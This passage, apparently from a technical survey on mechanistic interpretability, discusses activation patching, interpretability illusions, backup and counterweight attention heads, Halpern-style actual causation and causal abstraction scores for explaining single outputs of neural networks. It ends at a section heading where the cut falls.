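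### When the output word is random

The one hidden factor is chance, when a program draws each word at random. The scores then explain only how likely the word was.

If the program has stored its random number, we can also rerun the draw with the patch, but whether the word changes may depend on the order in which the program lists the words, which has nothing to do with the network or the patch. Suppose that the network gives "are" a probability of 10%, "is" 60% and "was" 30%, and that a patch raises "are" to 30% and lowers "was" to 10%, leaving "is" unchanged. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and finds the word whose share of that range contains it. If it lists the words in the order given here, a draw of 0.2 yields "is" without the patch and "are" with it. If it lists "is" first, the same draw yields "is" both times.

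It therefore makes more sense to explain the probability of a randomly drawn word than why that word was drawn. The random draw doesn't prevent us from explaining the rest of a longer answer, because the drawn word becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, and we can hold it fixed like any other part of the prompt.

### Patches that work through inactive pathways

We can know exactly what a patched network does and still not know how the unpatched network produced its output. Researchers argued about this in 2023 and 2024, mainly over patches that replace only part of an activation.

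The numbers in an activation often carry several pieces of information in overlapping patterns. To change only one piece, researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers, and patch only the activation's value along that direction. Distributed alignment search automates this by searching for directions that produce the desired change in the output when patched.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network with one input x, three hidden numbers and one output y:

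h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies its input to its output by way of h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is 0 on every input. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives an output of 5, as one would expect. Now suppose we instead patch along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. This sets h₁ + h₂ to its source value, 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at its base value, 1. So h₁ becomes 3, h₂ becomes 2, and

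y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is again exactly what the source input would have produced. But the sum h₁ + h₂ varies with the input only because of h₁, and affects the output only because of h₂, which is inactive in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They searched for a direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second, using a block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along the direction they found closed 46.7% of the score gap between the two names on average, while patching the block's entire activation widened the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence the rest of the network, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random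 numbers.

A direction in the main list of numbers that passes from layer to layer behaved very differently. Patching it shifted the gap by 140.7%, more than enough to reverse the average preference, and by 127.5% after removal of the part that the most relevant later heads ignore. The method can therefore find genuine signals too.

The result for the block could also mean that it contains two signals that normally cancel, like the two routes from X to Y in Woodward's theory, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because similar directions should exist in every such block between two parts of the network that communicate. But they acknowledged that the true explanation is hard to define.

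In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They view these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argued that the test for illusions fails on the toy network. The test removes any part of a direction that doesn't affect the output, then patches along the rest. Even for h₃, which carries the signal, this gives 1.8 instead of 5.

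That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the patch gives the full 5, but the suspect direction then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspect direction gives 2.6. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though not for quite the reason they give. They also mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall larger.

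Wu and colleagues also questioned the measure. The patch that closed 46.7% of the score gap made GPT-2 small switch names only 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything relevant. A fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would close about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three patches that each close half the gap would together reverse the answer. Either measure may suit an explanation of one output, depending on whether we want to explain which name the network produced or how much higher it scored that name than the other.

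The most important objection for single cases concerns a different experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues had searched for a new direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction only has to make the network give the source input's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so a search that only has to change one output has many possible directions to choose from. Finding one that changes "Paris" to "Rome" therefore tells us little about how the network arrived at "Paris".

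Wu and colleagues are right that the patched behaviour is a real fact about the network, and someone could use it to control the output. But it doesn't show what produced the output on the original run. In the toy network, h₂ was 0 and would have been 0 on any other input, so it did no more to produce the output than the armed sprinkler did to keep the plant alive. This judgement assumes that h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the right parts to consider. Makelov and colleagues admit that the suspect direction looks like the genuine one if the same toy network is described in different coordinates. They argue that changing coordinates this way in a real network would mean mixing components that seem to do different jobs.

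### Activations a network would not normally produce

Later work has shown that the problem is not confined to one method. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared normal activations with those that three common kinds of intervention produce, including distributed alignment search. All three kinds took activations outside their normal distribution. (Christopher Potts is an author of both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.)

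This is hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first number from the normal point (1, 0) and the second from the normal point (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each number is normal on its own.

Patching in a whole activation from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. But the patched head's neighbours keep their activations from the base run, and the network may never produce that combination on an actual input.

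Grant and colleagues count an unusual activation as harmless for many purposes if the unusual part has no effect on later layers, and so none on the output. They call other cases "pernicious", and give a small example with three units that feed into a decision between classes A and B. On normal A inputs either unit 1 or unit 2 is active, and on normal B inputs all three are inactive. When they add the average difference between the classes to a B activation, the decision changes to A, as it would if the difference carried the class, but on one of the two B inputs the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a normal input from either class. When they move the altered activation back into the normal range for A, unit 3 becomes inactive and the decision no longer changes.

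Grant and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. While searching for a direction, they added a penalty for patched activations that were far from normal ones with the same high-level values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to normal without making the patches less accurate. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they have no general method for telling which unusual activations are harmful.

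This judgement is difficult to automate. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if it is more than 2 units from the average, on a scale that accounts for how the numbers normally vary together. It then labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. But distances on this scale grow with the number of values in the activation. If a head's activation consists of 64 numbers that follow a bell curve, an ordinary one is typically about 8 units from the average, so the default threshold would flag nearly everything. The size of the effect is also a poor guide, because a patch can have a large effect through the network's usual pathway.

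We can check a single run more directly by seeing whether the units through which the patch affects the output were active on either the base run or the source run. Grant and colleagues suggest a similar check. In the toy network, h₂ is 0 on both runs and becomes 2 only under the patch.

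## When do tests on one run miss the cause of the output?

A patched activation may have helped cause an output even if the patch leaves that output unchanged. Ruling the activation out assumes that an effect always depends on its causes. In David Lewis's 1973 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c didn't. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation but not necessary for it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers rely on the test anyway, and so miss causes in predictable ways.

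### Redundant causes and silent backups

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, each pass on the name "Mary" with a strength of 1, and that a later unit U adds the two signals but can't go above 1:

U = min(1, A + B)

On this run A = 1, B = 1 and U = 1. If we disable only A or only B, U is still 1. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Each cause is enough to produce the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on either one alone.

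In preemption, as with the gardener and the armed sprinkler, a backup stands ready but does nothing. Let M be the main head, K a backup head that stays silent while M is active, and R an earlier signal that K needs in order to work:

K = R × (1 − M)
Y = M + K

On this run M = 1 and R = 1, so K = 0 and Y = 1. Knocking out heads gives the same results in both networks:

| | Two sufficient heads (A, B) | Main head and backup (M, K) |
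|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 1 | 1 |
| First head disabled | 1 | 1 |
| Second head disabled | 1 | 1 |
| Both disabled | 0 | 0 |

Yet A and B did the same work, while M did everything and K did nothing. Mueller writes that simple ablation (disabling a component) would find the main head and miss only the backup. That can be true only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss of the main head.

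Mueller expects redundancy to be common in networks because all the neurons in a layer act at the same time on what comes next, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both help to predict the name of a country. Engineers can often remove parts of a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which also suggests redundancy.

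However, Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects inside networks mostly add up, so disabling one of several helpful components usually lowers the score a little, and a researcher can find the component by measuring that drop. Measuring scores helps less when we want to explain which word the network produced. Suppose that ten heads each add 0.5 to the gap between "Mary" and "John", and the rest of the network subtracts 2.2, leaving a gap of 2.8. Disabling any one head reduces the gap to 2.3, which is easy to measure, but the network still prefers "Mary" until we disable six heads.

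Researchers have documented backup heads, but not simultaneous overdetermination. Wang and colleagues found that three "name-mover" heads copy the name to the output in GPT-2 small's name task, and that other heads take over when those three are disabled. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, disabling the three main heads reduced the average gap between the two names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29. Disabling them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each head separately.

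### The hiker and the boulder

In Ned Hall's example of the third problem, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder hardly caused the hiker to survive. Dependence is not transitive, because C can depend on B and B on A without C depending on A.

For a network version, let X be a distracting signal that lowers the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 3, and D a later head that responds to the distraction by raising the gap by 3:

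D = X
gap = 2 − 3X + 3D

On this run X = 1, D = 1 and the gap is 2. If we remove D, the gap falls to −1 and the network writes "John". If we remove X, D falls to 0, so D depends on X. But the gap stays at 2, because X's effects along its two routes cancel, as in the example of direct and total causes. A researcher who keeps only components whose removal changes the output would keep D and drop X, and could not explain why D was active.

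Mueller cites a condition from Joseph Halpern that guarantees transitivity. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C must go through B. A single neuron rarely meets either requirement. If three layers of 1,000 neurons lie between A and C, a billion paths connect them. Only something like a layer's complete output lies on every path, and that is hard to interpret.

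Mueller's case study concerns Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. In 2024, Marks and colleagues traced this prediction to two mechanisms, one that continues sequences in general and one that copies earlier patterns from the same text. They described the network in terms of features, which are patterns of activation identified by a separately trained tool, because people can often interpret them. Their circuit showed nothing leading into the layer 3 feature for continuing sequences, because they had kept only features that affected the final prediction.

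Mueller repeated the search with the same method, but measured effects on that layer-3 feature instead of on the output. This time the search found a chain in which features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next detect runs of numbers in any order, and features in the one after that detect increasing runs. A parallel chain starts with features for commas and narrows to features for commas in lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the skill. Mueller labelled the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote. It shows that filtering features by their effect on the output can remove the earlier features that an important feature depends on. It doesn't show how often dependence fails to be transitive.

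### Holding the backup still

In the preemption example, M caused the output because K was in fact silent. The remedy is the one that worked for the sprinkler: hold the backup at its actual value, then vary the candidate cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simple version. X, which may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

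- AC1: X had the value in question, and the outcome occurred.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold W at its actual values and set X to some other value, the outcome does not occur.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

With K held at its actual value of 0, setting M to 0 gives Y = 0 + 0 = 0, so M was a cause. R was not, because the output can't fall to 0 as long as M is 1, whatever else we hold fixed. In a network, the test adds one step to activation patching. When we change M, we also overwrite K with its activation from the unaltered run.

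Nearly everyone agrees that the preempting event is a cause, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the metaphysics of causation mentions two dissenters, Beckers and Vennekens. The same entry describes a harder kind of preemption, in which nothing stops the backup until after the effect. For example, a patient dies of a morphine overdose before her terminal disease can kill her. This shouldn't happen within a forward pass, because nothing in the pass comes after the scores. If a backup had no influence on the scores, the reason should be somewhere in the activations, where we can hold it fixed.

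With the two sufficient heads, by contrast, setting A to 0 while holding B at 1 still gives U = 1, so under the definition neither head alone is a cause. The pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each head part of a cause. Among the ten heads that each add 0.5, any six together are a cause of "Mary" rather than "John", and there are 210 ways to choose six.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) describes a score for such cases, called responsibility, which researchers have applied to the input features of classifiers. A feature's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other features that must change before it makes a difference. Each of the ten heads therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. That may be the most anyone can say about a single head when the heads in effect vote on the answer.

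The test gives the right result for the hiker's boulder case. Removing X raises the gap to 5 if we hold D at 1, and leaves it at 2 if we hold nothing fixed. The network writes "Mary" either way, so X was not a cause of that choice.

The results depend on which variables the model contains. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that adding variables can distinguish two scenarios that look the same in a model with fewer variables. But adding variables can also make something count as a cause when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a switch F sends a signal down either a right-hand route (R = F) or a left-hand route (L = 1 − F), and the output is 1 if the signal arrives by either. With F = 1, the signal goes right, so L = 0. If we hold L at 0 and set F to 0, the signal doesn't arrive, so F counts as a cause, even though the output would be 1 for either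 setting of F if L were free to change.

Halpern handles such cases by ruling out tests that require a less normal situation than the actual one, such as a train not taking the left-hand track when the points are set to the left. It is hard to see how normality could separate the useful test with K from the misleading one with L in a network, because in both tests the activation that we hold fixed no longer depends on its inputs.

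### One route at a time

In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward counts X as an actual cause of Y if there is a route from X to Y such that some intervention on X changes Y when we hold the direct causes of Y that are off the route at their actual values. His test is close to one in a 2001 paper by Hitchcock that rejects the transitivity of causation. It agrees with Halpern's test for the main head and its backup. M has a direct route to Y, K is off that route, and Y depends on M when K is held at 0, so M counts as a cause.

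The route test fails when the route that could serve as a backup also carried the signal on this run. In an example of Halpern's, a signal A reaches two units, B = A and C = A, and the output D is 1 if either B or C is 1. On this run all four are 1. Setting A to 0 makes everything 0, so A passes even the but-for test. But to test the route through B, we have to hold C at 1, so D stays 1 when we set A to 0. The same happens when we test the route through C and hold B at 1. By the route test, then, A made no difference. This could easily occur in a transformer, where several heads can read the same earlier signal. Halpern's definition correctly counts A as a cause because it doesn't require us to hold any other unit fixed.

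Woodward also gives a more permissive version, in which we may set the variables off the route to other values as long as Y would still have its actual value when X has its actual value. We can then set C to 0, because B alone keeps D at 1, and with C at 0, D depends on A. This version also counts each of two heads that are each sufficient for the output as a cause, which fits the ordinary judgement that both rocks broke the bottle.

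But the permissive test also counts some things that did nothing as causes. In a case that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The antidote would have kept the coffee harmless even with poison in it, so the test allows us to imagine that the coffee was poisoned. In that imagined case the person would die without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Similarly, a head that protects an answer against a certain distraction would count as a cause even on runs without any distraction. Halpern's stricter definition seems the better choice for explaining one output, even if we often get a group of components from it when we hoped for a single one.

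### Backups or counterweights?

Gong and colleagues ran a test very similar to Halpern's on GPT-2 small, but on averages over many sentences. After disabling the three main heads, they froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact network. This reduced the gap between the names by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. With the backups frozen, disabling the main heads therefore reduces the gap by about 0.85, three times the 0.28 reduction seen when nothing is frozen.

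The gap was still well above zero, so in the average case the three heads were not an actual cause of the choice of name, even with the known backups frozen. Other components were enough to produce the choice by themselves, or they compensated in ways that the freeze did not block. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the main heads have been removed. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered the gap by 0.90, more than freezing the eight known backups did.

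The backups also contributed to the gap before the removal. Their direct contribution averaged 0.57 in the intact network and rose to 1.68 after the removal. Because they were already helping on a typical run, the case is a mixture of overdetermination and preemption, whereas Mueller counts it simply as preemption.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether networks have backups that switch on at all. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1, its actual value, through 0, which favours neither answer, to −1, the value it has for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

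contribution = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later units change gradually as the main signal weakens, whereas a backup triggered by failure should do nothing at first and then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope of contribution against signal strength that was reliably different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative, meaning that the unit supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, typically to within 9% of a unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. They conclude that such units are counterweights, which always oppose the main signal but oppose it less as it weakens.

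A gradual response doesn't settle what caused a particular output, however. In the example above, K = R × (1 − M) is itself a straight line in M. Compare two invented networks in which a main head adds 3 to the gap:

| | Backup (K = 3 − M) | Counterweight (K = −M) |
|---|---|---|
| Main head M | +3 | +3 |
| Other head K | 0 | −3 |
| Rest of the network | 0 | +3 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 |
| Gap without M | 3 | 3 |
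| Gap without M, with K held at its actual value | 0 | 0 |

Both heads have the same slope, and every test gives the same result. Under Halpern's definition, M is a cause in both networks. But in the network with the counterweight, M only offset the opposition that M itself had caused, and the rest of the network was enough for a gap of 3. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin adds poison only because a bodyguard has added an antidote. Under all versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, and Halpern again has to appeal to what is normal.

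To tell the two networks apart, we have to look at what K contributed on the actual run, which was nothing in one and −3 in the other. A negative slope is compatible with either, and also with the small positive contributions that Gong and colleagues measured. Real models may combine the two mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another makes the backup heads respond more strongly, while the heads that suppress copied words weaken until they suppress almost nothing.

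### Searching for actual causes

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) automates Halpern's definition. The method explains a prediction by true-or-false features of the input, and it requires a causal model of how those features affect one another. The program tries single features first and then larger sets. When it changes a candidate set, every other feature may either respond as the causal model specifies or stay at its actual value. To avoid testing every combination separately, the program calculates the range of outputs that a group of combinations could produce. If the prediction stays the same across the whole range, the program discards the group. If the prediction changes across the whole range, the program has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

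In their worked example, a network gives a loan applicant with negative cash flow, high expenses and no unsecured debt a risk score of 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. Lower expenses would bring the score down to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause by the but-for test. Changing the cash flow doesn't alter the rating, because in this applicant's circumstances the change would also lead to unsecured debt. If we hold unsecured debt at "none", changing the cash flow does alter the rating, so negative cash flow is also a cause, which the but-for test misses.

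The program finds every minimal cause, and 68.7% of the predictions it finished analysing had more than one. In a case study of a network that flags households for checks on their food benefits, treating the features as independent raised the typical number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of those were spurious. In the worst case, the computation required grows as 3ⁿ for n features, because each feature can be a candidate cause, held fixed or left free. With a three-minute limit, the program completed every test with 28 features and none with 34. The size of the network made little difference.

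Strobel and colleagues treat the network as a single rule from features to score. They neither test its internal activations as candidate causes nor hold them fixed, so their method can't show which attention heads produced an output. Extending it to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, where each head could be a candidate, held fixed or neither, would mean up to 3¹⁴⁴ combinations, about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even if each head could only be on or off.

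Checking a proposed cause is much easier than finding one. If someone claims that M caused the output and names K as the component to hold fixed, the normal run and one altered run are enough to confirm that M passes the test. To show that M was not a cause, researchers have to rule out every set of components that might be held fixed. They can therefore often establish that a head contributed to one output, but can rarely rule one out.

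### The same model, different causes

Claims about actual causes usually come after the fact, as Hitchcock remarks, because they depend on what happened as well as on what could have. The equations for the main head and its backup are the same on every run, but the cause isn't:

| M | R | K | Y | Cause of Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The main head |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The backup |
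| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The main head |

A correct general model includes both routes. To find out which one produced a given output, we need the values from that run and a test that holds the other route fixed. The model must also be detailed enough for the test. A model without K can still be right for every input, but it treats M and R alike, as the plant's model did with the gardener and the sprinkler. When M and R are both 1 in such a model, only the pair counts as a cause under Halpern's definition.

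## Does a causal abstraction that holds in general explain each single output?

To find out what caused an output, we need a causal model that is right about that run. A model that meets the definitions of causal abstraction is right about every run. But the scores researchers report are averages, which can be high even when the model is wrong about many runs.

### What an exact match requires

Let L be the network, treated as a causal model whose variables are its activations, and let H be the high-level model. The broadest definition, exact transformation, uses two translations. The first, τ (tau), turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of H. The other, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on H. As Geiger and colleagues set it out, H is an exact transformation of L if

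τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. Here Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, H_ω(i) is the high-level model under the translated intervention, and Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. The results must agree on every high-level variable, including the intermediate ones. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the equation covers ordinary runs as well as patched ones.

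Both translations may be partial, which means that some network states and some interventions have no translation. The equation makes no claim about those.

Constructive abstraction also requires the mapping to give each high-level variable its own set of network variables, with no overlap between sets, and a rule that converts those variables' values into a value of the high-level variable. According to *Causal Abstraction*, every mapping of this kind amounts to ignoring some of the network's variables, merging the others into groups, and merging values that don't need to be told apart.

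### The same-or-different network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with their small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each 0 or 1, with two for each pair. The first hidden layer measures how far each pair differs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, then p is the difference within the first pair and q the difference within the second. Four more units compute max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output layer adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. The whole network therefore reduces to

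y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

(The minus signs are essential. If the last two weights were +0.99, two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98 instead of 0, and the network would get them wrong. *Causal Abstraction* uses a larger version of the network, and its formula also subtracts these terms.)

The high-level model has inputs A₁ to A₄ and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
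- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

The mapping pairs each A with the corresponding x. B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the high-level model.

We now use (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base input. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so p = 0, q = 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is category 0, "different relations". If we patch in h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), p becomes 1 while q stays at 1. Then y = max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, and the output switches to category 1, "same relation". The high-level model predicts this switch, because B₁ on the source input and B₂ on the base input are both 0, which makes C equal to 1.

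One successful patch doesn't establish an exact abstraction, but in this network we can check every case. The output depends only on p and q, and with inputs of 0 and 1 each of them can only be 0 or 1, whether or not we patch. Four cases therefore cover all 16 inputs and every patch between them:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the cut-off at 0 | y | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
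| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

In all four cases, the category is the one the high-level model requires. *Causal Abstraction* checked the equation by computer for the larger version, which compares three shapes. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base input with one source input, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two.

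These weights were designed for this purpose. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they found the high-level variables only after rotating the activations into new coordinates. This raises the question of how freely one may choose the mapping between activations and high-level variables.

### From every input to this one

An exact abstraction holds for each input in its domain. This is easy to see in Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, because they write the equation with the input separate from the intervention and require it to hold for each input and each intervention. Fixing the input at (1, 1, 0, 1) leaves a set of claims about the run on that input and the versions of that run altered by interventions.

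Those claims have the form that Hitchcock and Woodward require of an explanation of one event:

A₁ = 1, A₂ = 1, A₃ = 0, A₄ = 1
B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂; B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄; C = 1 if B₁ = B₂ (each otherwise 0)
Therefore B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0

The starting values are true of this run, and the rules still hold under interventions that change the output. Together, they also predict what the output would have been in other cases. If the last two objects had matched, the answer would have been "same relation". The patch confirmed that the answer would also have been "same relation" if the network had represented the first two as different.

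An exact causal abstraction has no exceptions within its domain, unlike a generalisation such as "pressing the pedal makes cars accelerate", which can be true even if a car with a broken cable doesn't accelerate.

The abstraction brings the output under a rule, as a table listing the right answer for each of the 16 inputs would, but it also describes the inside of the network. Two networks could give the same output for every input but respond differently when we patch h₁ and h₂, and the abstraction would then hold for at most one of them under this mapping. Pîslar and colleagues call a model without any internal variables trivially faithful, because it includes nothing about the inside of the network that could be wrong.

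The high-level explanation can even be better than one in terms of activations. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying that it did so because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, the network would have given the same answer if its last two inputs had been 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The answer therefore depended on the fact that "the last two objects differed", and "h₄ was 1" includes a detail that made no difference.

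An exact abstraction therefore explains single outputs in Woodward's sense, but identifying which of the values were actual causes requires a further test.

### Outside the domain

It is easy to overstate which interventions an abstraction covers. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. Suppose we give the network the input (1, 1, 0, 0) and set both units to 1. Then B₁ = 1, and the high-level model gives C = 1. But p is now 2, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs "different relations".

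No input could have produced this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. *Causal Abstraction* deals with such cases by leaving the mapping undefined for activations that don't arise on any input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the term "interchange abstraction" for a weaker relation that need only hold for states arising from the network itself, because researchers often can't check any others. This restriction does little harm to explanations of ordinary outputs, since an ordinary run never leaves those states.

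The restriction on inputs matters more. The network will accept any numbers, including (200, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the high-level rules call for "same relation", which means y = 0. But p = 200 and q = 1, and so

y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01

The network outputs "different relations". If both differences are above zero and p is the larger, y is positive, giving this output, exactly when p is more than 199 times q. The high-level rules therefore still give the right category for (5, 2, 1, 0), although that input is also outside the domain. An abstraction that is exact on zeros and ones isn't guaranteed to hold for other inputs, and we can't tell from the abstraction alone which of them it fits.

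Even within the domain, the high-level model explains only the output's category, not its exact value. If the last two weights were −0.98, the output would be 0.02 whenever exactly one pair matched, and the same high-level model would still be an exact abstraction. With language models, researchers usually count a patch as a success if the highest-scoring token is the one the high-level model predicts, so an abstraction that passes this test can explain which token scored highest but not how probable it was.

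### Ninety per cent of what?

Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate transformation, which replaces the yes-or-no equation with a number. To calculate this number, we have to choose a measure of the distance between two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results, such as their average.

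The usual choice is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (tested patches after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction) / (all tested patches)

A network can perform a task perfectly and still get an imperfect score on this test, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, but the activation we have matched to the sum of the first two holds the sum of the last two. With base input (1, 3, 5) and source input (4, 5, 6), the high-level model predicts 9 + 5 = 14 after the patch. The network instead adds the 1 from the base input to the 11 from the source input, and outputs 12.

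But the score is less demanding than the definition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that the score uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. In *PLOT*, a method for finding which activations match which variables, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) accept that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs, but say it doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

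For single outputs, the biggest problem is the averaging, as it was with the scores for circuits. These two invented networks both score 90%:

| | Score on nine tenths of base inputs | Score on the remaining tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Network 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The causal model holds for 90% of Network 1's inputs, but this doesn't help us explain an output from the other 10%. In Network 2, the model is fairly accurate for every input but never exact.

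The average score still limits how many base inputs can fail badly. If every base input is tested equally often, a score of 90% means that at most a tenth of them fail every test and at most a fifth fail half or more of their tests. So the high-level model is probably a decent guide to an output picked at random. But people usually ask about a particular output because it seems odd, and odd outputs may well be concentrated among the failures.

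An average error can fail to describe any single case. *Causal Abstraction* compares ordinary addition with a model that can add only multiples of ten. Suppose we round all numbers down to the nearest ten. For 12 + 15 = 27, the coarse model gives 10 + 10 = 20, which is correct because 27 rounds down to 20. For 17 + 15 = 32, it also gives 20, but 32 rounds down to 30. The average error is 4.5, although the error for each sum is either 0 or 10.

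We could report the largest error instead of the average, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019. A limit on the largest error applies to every run, so it carries over to single cases, as an exact abstraction does. But if the score counts only matches and mismatches, a single failure gives the worst possible result. The largest error is also hard to establish by sampling. If one patch in a thousand fails, 3,000 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing every failure.

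*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats these scores as statistical estimates and calculates their uncertainty. By the paper's simplest formula, it takes about 18,400 random tests to estimate an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. More efficient methods reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. Asiaee also insists that researchers state which inputs and interventions they are averaging over, because changing either one changes the claim. For instance, giving each high-level variable a 10% chance of being replaced is a much milder test than giving each a 50% chance. These practices make the average more trustworthy, but even an exact average doesn't show whether we have Network 1 or Network 2.

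### Where real abstractions hold

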